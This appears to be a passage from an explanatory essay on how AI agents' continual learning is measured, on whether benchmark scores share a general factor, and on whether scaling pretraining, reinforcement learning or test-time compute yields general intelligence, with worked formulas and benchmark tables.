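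A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum − score without).

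If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the remaining 60 points, or 25%. Even a perfect learner would usually fall short of 100%, since it must attempt the first problems before it has learned anything.

In one of the benchmark's six fields, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has cryptic names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent gets a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

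Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, with its whole history in context. It gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Some systems kept relying on early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues looked at the first problem after each change in conditions to see what carried over. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with plain context, showed almost no benefit from experience on those problems. These models are now well behind the best.

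Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tested newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times with fixed weights, and 21 to 30 college students tried each game too. "Improvement" is the difference between the average of the first two or three plays and the average of the last two or three:

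| Player | Best play | Average play | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (OpenCode) | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenCode) | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, memory erased after each play | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

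Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students reached higher peaks than any agent, but this compares the best of more than 20 people with an agent's typical result. The three leading agents had higher average scores than the top students and improved at least as much. The run without memory used a simpler harness, but it still suggests the agents' improvement came mostly from experience. Some students stopped testing ideas in later plays of one game, so effort may explain part of the difference.

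The agents improved less when a game's appearance changed but its rules didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per play when a game stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when its characters or layout changed. Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which position on a menu had worked and chose the same position on a different menu. In a gem-making game, one memory method turned a single failure into a rule against many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

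*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer maintaining an old processor design first works out which bug fixes it needs and finally writes a notice to customers. An agent must meet every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, before moving to the next assignment. With one chance to revise after feedback, Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of assignments and completing all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

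Those figures are weak evidence about learning. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of those it reached at the next four levels, so it didn't get steadily worse as the work went on. It finished few ladders because one failure ends the attempt. The ladders it climbed furthest may also have been easier. According to the benchmark's paper, isolating what agents learned from earlier tasks would require another run with their memory reset before each task. Although long for a benchmark, Opus 5's entire run took 59 hours of working time, which is short for a job.

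### Why developers don't just keep training

Researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on a new task can overwrite a skill it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the skills share the same weights.

Even a model with only two weights can forget what it learned when it is trained on new data. Suppose it predicts delivery times by adding a days if a parcel is heavy and b days if it is fragile. Parcels that are both take two days, and the model has learned a = 1 and b = 1. A developer now trains it only on heavy parcels that aren't fragile, which take three days. Training raises a to 3 but doesn't change b, because none of the new parcels are fragile. The model now predicts four days for a heavy, fragile parcel instead of two, even though a = 3 and b = −1 would fit both kinds.

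Replay, a method that mixes old examples into the training data, would lead the model to the better answer. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, or freeze the main network and train a small set of extra weights for each new task.

Continual learning methods can work over long periods in a narrow field. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data, during which 25 product configurations appeared. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining repeatedly is often impractical in such factories. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as simply training further on new data. But predicting when machines need maintenance is a single kind of task with measurable results.

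After each update to a general model, the developer would have to check that none of its thousands of skills had deteriorated, including the safe behaviour it was trained to show. Lessons from one customer could expose private information to another, so each customer might need separate weights. The feedback could also be wrong, and a mistake in the weights is harder to find and delete than a mistake in a note. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop. Even if he is right, developers would still need to test each update and protect customers' privacy. Patel predicted in December 2025 that labs would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

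### A fair test against a new employee

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes in *Andrej Karpathy*, suggests thinking of an agent as an employee or intern you would hire. A fair test could place several agents and several ordinary new hires on similar teams for a few months, with the same documents, software and chances to ask questions. The work would have to depend on local rules that no model could have seen in training. Some rules would change partway through, and old tasks would return after a long gap to test for forgetting. The testers would record supervisors' time and the cost of computation, and would either forbid outside retraining or count it as part of the agent's experience.

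They would also need to test newcomers at the end. Suppose an employee scores 50 in the first week and 80 in the eighth, while an agent goes from 70 to 76. In the eighth week, a new hire scores 54 on the same tasks and a fresh copy of the agent scores 74, so the tasks have become about four points easier. By Asawa and colleagues' formula, the employee has gained 26 ÷ 46, or 57%, and the agent 2 ÷ 26, or 8%. If both improved steadily, the agent would still have produced better work than the employee until nearly the seventh week.

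## Do usefulness and adaptability rise together?

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and this pattern is stronger than it is in people. But most of the studies behind this finding compare tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't show whether more useful models are also more adaptable. The few direct comparisons suggest that models rank in roughly the same order on tests of usefulness and tests of adaptability, although one score can rise sharply while the other barely changes.

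### How psychologists find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on very different mental tests were correlated. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Across a wide range of human tests, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis looks for a hidden factor that could account for such correlations. It gives each test a loading, which is the test's correlation with that factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.7, and nothing else connects them, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the real correlations. The average of the squared loadings is the share of the variance in test-takers' scores that the factor explains. For these two tests, it is (0.81 + 0.49) ÷ 2, or 65%. In people, a general factor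 known as g typically explains 40% to 50%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that one mental ability causes it. Psychologists agree on the pattern but have argued for a century about its cause. One alternative is that every test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them.

### The same analysis for language models

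Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated models as the test-takers. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single strong factor, and so did Krakauer's much smaller study:

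| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The 90% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because Krakauer used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, and it gives higher percentages when there are few tests. If five tests all correlated at 0.5, the first component would capture 60% of the variation, while factor analysis would give 50%.

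Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac's typical test had 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and long tests have less random error to weaken the correlations. The average correlation among their six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, so they were more alike than the tests in a good human battery. Studies also differ in how many factors they find. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 analysis by Burnell and others found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

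Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks and found a weaker factor, with the first component capturing about half the variance. The second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, gave positive weight to tests of agents and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the writer recognised this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

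### Models that improve together

Two unrelated abilities will correlate in any sample that mixes old AI models with new ones, because later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age, but among children born in the same month, shoe size would be a poor predictor of vocabulary. Abilities may also correlate because most models learn from overlapping web text and their developers work on the same well-known benchmarks.

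Krakauer tested for this by removing the part of each score that release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so release date alone doesn't explain the factor. But the correction doesn't account for model size, which can differ between models released on the same day. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated with their general factor at 0.54.

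Krakauer also suggests that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, because most correlations between tests turned negative once it was removed. The average correlation of −0.24 is weak evidence for this, because arithmetic alone would give an average close to −1/4. When five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting their common component leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so some must be negative when others are positive. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more interesting: competition mathematics with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with short programs.

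The Epoch essay describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies everything, and improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Claude is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, a model's high average is a poor guide to how it will do at tasks its developers did not work on.

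### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken every benchmark, so a plain average would favour those that took the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by using overlaps. If model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the same medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test put both models and all three tests on one scale. Epoch AI estimates everything together with the formula

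expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To get a rating, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last row below applies the formula to a capability of 169, GPT-6 Astra's reported score:

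| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 very well but is useless for comparing models near 169.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They concede that no single number can really capture a model's abilities. Their predictions were fairly good on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test, and several scored lower than predicted on a test with images. Fithian points out that the index gains breadth but becomes harder to interpret. A capability score of 150 doesn't correspond to a specific task, whereas a METR time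 horizon at least refers to hours of human work.

The index also can't serve as the "useful" side of a comparison with adaptability, because it includes ARC-AGI alongside coding and office tests.

### A tie that lasted two days

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the published rankings seemed to contradict each other. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Astra ranked clearly first on Epoch's index, with 169. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Astra 61 on its own Intelligence Index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for Sol.

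Both index figures were correct. Willison quotes the launch-day post in which Artificial Analysis announced the tie, and Epoch's newsletter still gave Astra 169 in November. But Epoch's figure was less complete than it looked, because it included only one coding result for Astra at launch. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on nearly all the coding tests.

The tie ended almost immediately, on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index and put Astra four points ahead of Sol. After a second revision, it reported a six-point lead on 9 September, 53 to 47. Both revisions changed the tests while the models stayed the same. The first dropped a science test on which the best models were already close to the maximum score, added long office projects and professional documents, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. The second added a harder test of work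 in a computer terminal.

That terminal test counts for 10% of the index. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 59.1% and Sol 39.9% on it, so the test accounts for about 1.9 of the six points. Astra's hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one) fell from 92% to 51%. That rate has a weight of 5%, so the drop probably adds another two points. Making up fewer answers makes a model more useful, but it has little to do with learning an unfamiliar game.

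An average can also stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than Sol on the long office projects but about 45 lower on a version of GDPval, the test of typical professional tasks. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 63% of its comparisons with Sol on the office projects and 44% on GDPval. Astra took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that combined scores contain a lot of measurement noise. A difference of a point or two in a combined score therefore means little.

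On the revised index, the three leading models with comparable results come in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index, September | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 7.8% |

Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, so the agreement is only suggestive. The sizes of the gaps are harder to explain. They don't come from the harness, because all three models used the same one.

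ARC-AGI-3 may be a very steep test, meaning that a small rise in ability produces a large rise in score. If it had ARC-AGI's slope in Epoch's formula, going from 7.8% to 62.7% would take a rise of about 14 points, which is a lot for two months and more than two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. With a steeper slope, a smaller rise would be enough, and ARC Prize did find an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models played efficiently once they understood a game. Or Astra may have improved at something the Artificial Analysis index hardly measures. None of the index's tests requires a model to discover the rules of an unfamiliar world, and practice on similar games could have raised that ability without helping much with office work.

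### Two tests of adaptability

The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are meant to measure adaptation to new rules, so the gap between the scores can't be evidence of a conflict between usefulness and adaptability.

Much of it reflects how much harder the games are. ARC Prize lists 19 models released between July and November 2026 with scores on both the puzzles and the games, and DeepSeek's model ranks twelfth on each. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.89. Part of that comes from newer models being better at both, and the list doesn't show which harness each model used. GPT-5.6, however, ranks sixth on the puzzles and eleventh on the games, while Grok 4.7 ranks sixteenth on the puzzles and tenth on the games.

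Difficulty doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's low score on the games, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles, less than six points above DeepSeek's model, but its 72.4% on the games was far higher. A more generous harness may have helped Sonnet. But when OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves, its score on the public games roughly tripled, and the same gain would bring DeepSeek's model only to 17%. The rest of the gap is probably because DeepSeek's model had more practice on puzzles or is worse at exploring.

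The Epoch essay proposes a better way to settle whether the general factor extends to unfamiliar tasks, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and see whether scores on it follow the factor. But outsiders don't know what models have seen. The test also has to be run while models' scores differ, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. The leading companies' best models all scored below 1% on the games in the spring and close to 100% by mid-November, so the games separated them for only a few months.

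### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

All these comparisons are valid only if a test called "reasoning" measures reasoning in whoever takes it. Evidence that a test measures the intended ability in people (its construct validity) doesn't automatically carry over to machines. *Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and warns that claims can be poorly supported when tasks are only weakly linked to the abilities they are supposed to represent.

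Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into categories from human psychology and put three under fluid reasoning. One was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. If the label fitted, HellaSwag should have correlated most strongly with the other two reasoning tests, which were about arithmetic. It correlated with those at only 0.45 and 0.58, but at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. One arithmetic test was short and therefore noisy, but correcting for that would raise the 0.45 only to about 0.53. The model built on the full set of human categories gave no interpretable result either. A strong general factor in these tests is therefore poor evidence of fluid intelligence, and the researchers left open whether they had measured intelligence or achievement.

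The opposite approach is to remove knowledge from tests so that only reasoning remains. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), researchers at Meta, argue that this separates reasoning from the situations in which people use it, and that nobody has shown that success on ARC-AGI predicts practical usefulness. Their 820 problems combine several kinds of thinking with common knowledge. One shows a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. Solving the problem requires knowing roughly when ZIP codes began and noticing that the letter is dated too early to have one.

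Testing knowledge and reasoning together is much closer to how people think at work. An accountant reasons with what she knows about tax, and a test that excluded it would miss most of her skill. But combining the two makes failures harder to interpret, since a model that misses the ZIP code might lack the fact or might have failed to check it. Chollet removed knowledge from the ARC tasks to keep prior learning from raising the score. *GIM* instead protected against memorised answers by keeping all its questions private until the models had taken them.

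Models ranked much the same across the categories of *GIM*, which looks like another general factor. Patel, Rezende and McClain attribute this to the problems, each of which draws on several abilities. Settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. Google's Gemma 4 fell from 0.17 to −0.85 when its reasoning was switched off, and about three points separated the weakest model from the strongest.

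*GIM* compared the models with 246 people, who could use any tools, including AI. The average participant scored 0.13, near the middle of the models, while the top 15 together scored 1.73, above every model working alone. The top 15 may have reasoned better than the models or just picked the best of several AI answers, but the study couldn't tell which. Nobody took the test without access to AI, so the results can't show whether *GIM* measures the same thing in people as in machines.

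## Does scaling produce general intelligence?

Scaling means improving AI models by adding computation, data or model size. Supporters expect enough of it to produce general intelligence, while critics think some essential ability would still be missing. The two sides often mean different things by the word, because developers can add computation at three stages:

| Stage | Where the extra computation goes | Example |
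|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A bigger network and more text | GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | More practice on problems that a scoring system grades | o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length |
| Test-time compute | Longer reasoning, or more agents, on each problem | The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem |

AGI researchers mainly scaled pretraining from 2019 to 2024, according to ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Scaling it did little to improve adaptation. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on the first ARC test, despite its size. The reasoning model o3 had already scored over 75%. In early 2025, the claim that scaling had failed could have been true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning and test-time compute. The latter two are hard to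 separate because developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

### What the scaling law predicts

As a model and its training data grow, its prediction error in pretraining falls along a smooth curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

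L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and L is the average over many tokens. A token the model gave a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave a 1% probability has a loss of 4.61. N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly.

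Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The first row below is Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

| N | D | Computation | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

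Using 100 times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 6%, although it halves the part above E, from 0.25 to 0.12. Halving that part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, so these numbers are only illustrative.

The formula predicts how well a model will do on more text like its training text. It has no term for how unfamiliar a situation is, and an average over all text can hide the changes that matter most for general intelligence. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on working out an unfamiliar rule, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 99%, up from 1%. The loss falls by less than 0.0005, about a hundredth of the difference between the first two rows. A model can therefore gain a major new ability with only a tiny fall in loss, and loss can fall much further without such a gain. *OpenAI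 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Why prediction might lead to general abilities

Supporters of scaling argue that a network can predict varied text very well only by learning general methods. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any network to memorise their products, but the procedure for multiplying them is short. A network that has to predict products, proofs, legal arguments and football reports should eventually do best by learning procedures that work across many kinds of text.

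A predictor is also a compressor. A program can store likely tokens in fewer bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built GPT-4.5 similarly thought that a model that compresses better also generalizes better, so small improvements in loss could have large effects on what it can do.

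GPT-4.5's score on the ARC puzzles doesn't fit this view well. A network can also lower its loss with shortcuts. For example, a network that can work out a product's last digit and approximate size can predict several of the digits without being able to multiply. Training reinforces both the shortcut and the general procedure, so we can't tell from the loss alone which one the network has learned.

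The other main argument for scaling is that later models have repeatedly done things critics said language models couldn't do. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later models had fixed most of the flaws on Gary Marcus's lists. In July, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge extrapolated the trend and predicted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year, and they did so in about two months.

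This record is a good reason to hesitate before calling an ability out of reach. It is weaker evidence that scaling produces general methods, because developers can train on examples like the failures that critics publish.

### What the critics think is missing

The best-known critics of scaling disagree about what language models lack. Chollet mainly criticizes pretraining, and wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He thinks a general system needs both the pattern recognition that neural networks are good at and a search through explicit, step-by-step programs. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build a system that works like a programmer, keeping a library of reusable pieces and assembling them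 into a new program for each problem.

Chollet welcomed the reasoning models of late 2024 as a real advance, and he doesn't object to computation as such. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he expected a leading model to saturate it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. After Astra's result in September, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected.

Yann LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In talks, he has supported this by estimating that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes (16,000 waking hours at two million bytes a second), roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants machines to learn from video by predicting what will happen next in abstract terms rather than predicting every pixel. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because much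 of what the eye sends is repetitive and children born blind still develop general intelligence.

LeCun has also argued that small errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice an error and go back to fix it, and some have written long proofs that passed a computer check.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), one of the essays that supporters of scaling cite most, Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But he thinks language models are a poor example of this because they depend on a limited supply of human text. In his view, a model that imitates text learns what a person would say next, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen if it acts. He thinks more computation would help most in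 a system that keeps learning from its own experience. Reinforcement learning has made his contrast between imitating and acting less sharp, since models now act and see the results during training.

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need symbolic models of the world, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate step by step. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In December 2025 he said that language models were useful but would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

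Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 looked much like the symbolic models Marcus had asked for. Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the day of the results. He also called the system impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected it to perform best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended real-world work.

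Marcus has a good case that explicit models help with unfamiliar problems. But he had also doubted that language models could develop them by becoming bigger and better trained, and Astra apparently wrote its symbolic notes as ordinary text. If OpenAI did not build in a separate symbolic component, a descendant of the language models he criticised learned the ability he said they lacked. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, but for the same reason they cannot tell how far he was right. A further test is the bet on ten tasks that he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

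Doubts about scaling used to be the majority view. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the growth in reinforcement learning came later and it isn't clear whether the respondents would call Astra a scaled-up version of those approaches or something new.

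### Where nobody can check the answer

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize made a more precise claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, before any model had done well on the games. They wrote that reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. They found the dependence on knowledge strange because they believe that human reasoning ability isn't tied to knowledge of a field.

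People can reason about unfamiliar things, but they reason much better about familiar ones. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students four cards and asked which ones they had to turn over to see if a rule was being broken. Almost nobody chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three-quarters did when it was about the legal age for drinking beer, although the logic was the same.

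The claim about knowledge has since become harder to defend for models too. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to depend as little as possible on learned knowledge, and the best models now play them efficiently. Chollet could reply that the models had practised on similar games, which would count as a kind of knowledge, and nobody outside the companies can rule that out. But success on the games is little evidence about whether models need an exact check, since a player either completes a level or doesn't.

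Research judgement is a better test of that part of the claim, because it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models had scored near chance and one had scored below it.

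With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results don't show that models have become worse. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large for luck to explain easily. The models also contain an enormous amount of knowledge about machine learning, so a lack of knowledge probably isn't what limits them.

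The November rerun is interesting because models improved so much on other tasks during the same months. If practice on problems with exact answers built a general ability to reason, some of that ability should have carried over to comparing research plans. It apparently didn't, at least not enough to detect with 92 pairs. The experts' labels are only opinions, so a model could disagree with them and be right, but a model with better judgement than the experts would be unlikely to score at chance.

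Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and Epoch's employees got better work from models on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that needed judgement. Naam adds that between June and October, OpenAI's estimate of how long a task its models can handle in real work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. If that estimate is right, the gap between how models perform on tidy tests and in messy real work has been widening.

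An exact check makes progress much easier, but models also do well at many tasks without one. On GDPval, for instance, models often matched professionals by autumn 2025. For such tasks, developers can train on people's preferences or have another model mark an answer against a checklist. These substitutes work reasonably well when an expert can recognise good work by looking at it, but badly when even experts disagree or need years to tell whether the work was good.

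### Were the recent gains scaling at all?

OpenAI's records suggest that larger pretraining runs had little to do with its progress for almost three years. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 base models (models that have had only pretraining), measured on a fixed sample of its own code. It called the loss log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling law. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz observes that the loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the switch to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

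Progress on broader measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

The industry-wide trend partly hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 but Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The simplest explanation may be that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, though many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with the research. The reinforcement learning explanation fits the timing well, but two companies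 are a small sample.

Pretraining then started to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. overfeed.news reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI's forecast is hard to test because it isn't specific about which capabilities will appear.

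Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figures rule out a plateau in the loss, which would have shown up as a flat line. They don't directly contradict Chollet's claim that pretraining had plateaued on generalization, which the loss doesn't measure.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR now puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

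The acceleration may also just reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on computers it already had. If so, the trend should flatten once the backlog is gone.

Techkoll reports that measures of capability did not also accelerate in early 2026, as they should have if lower loss translated directly into ability. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, so one model can gain a lot from thinking longer while another gains from better pretraining. OpenAI's models may have relied first on longer thinking and later on pretraining, which would keep overall progress fairly steady. METR presents this as a hypothesis from unfinished research.

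Anthropic's data fit the idea that loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Techkoll reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on Epoch's index with almost no change in loss.

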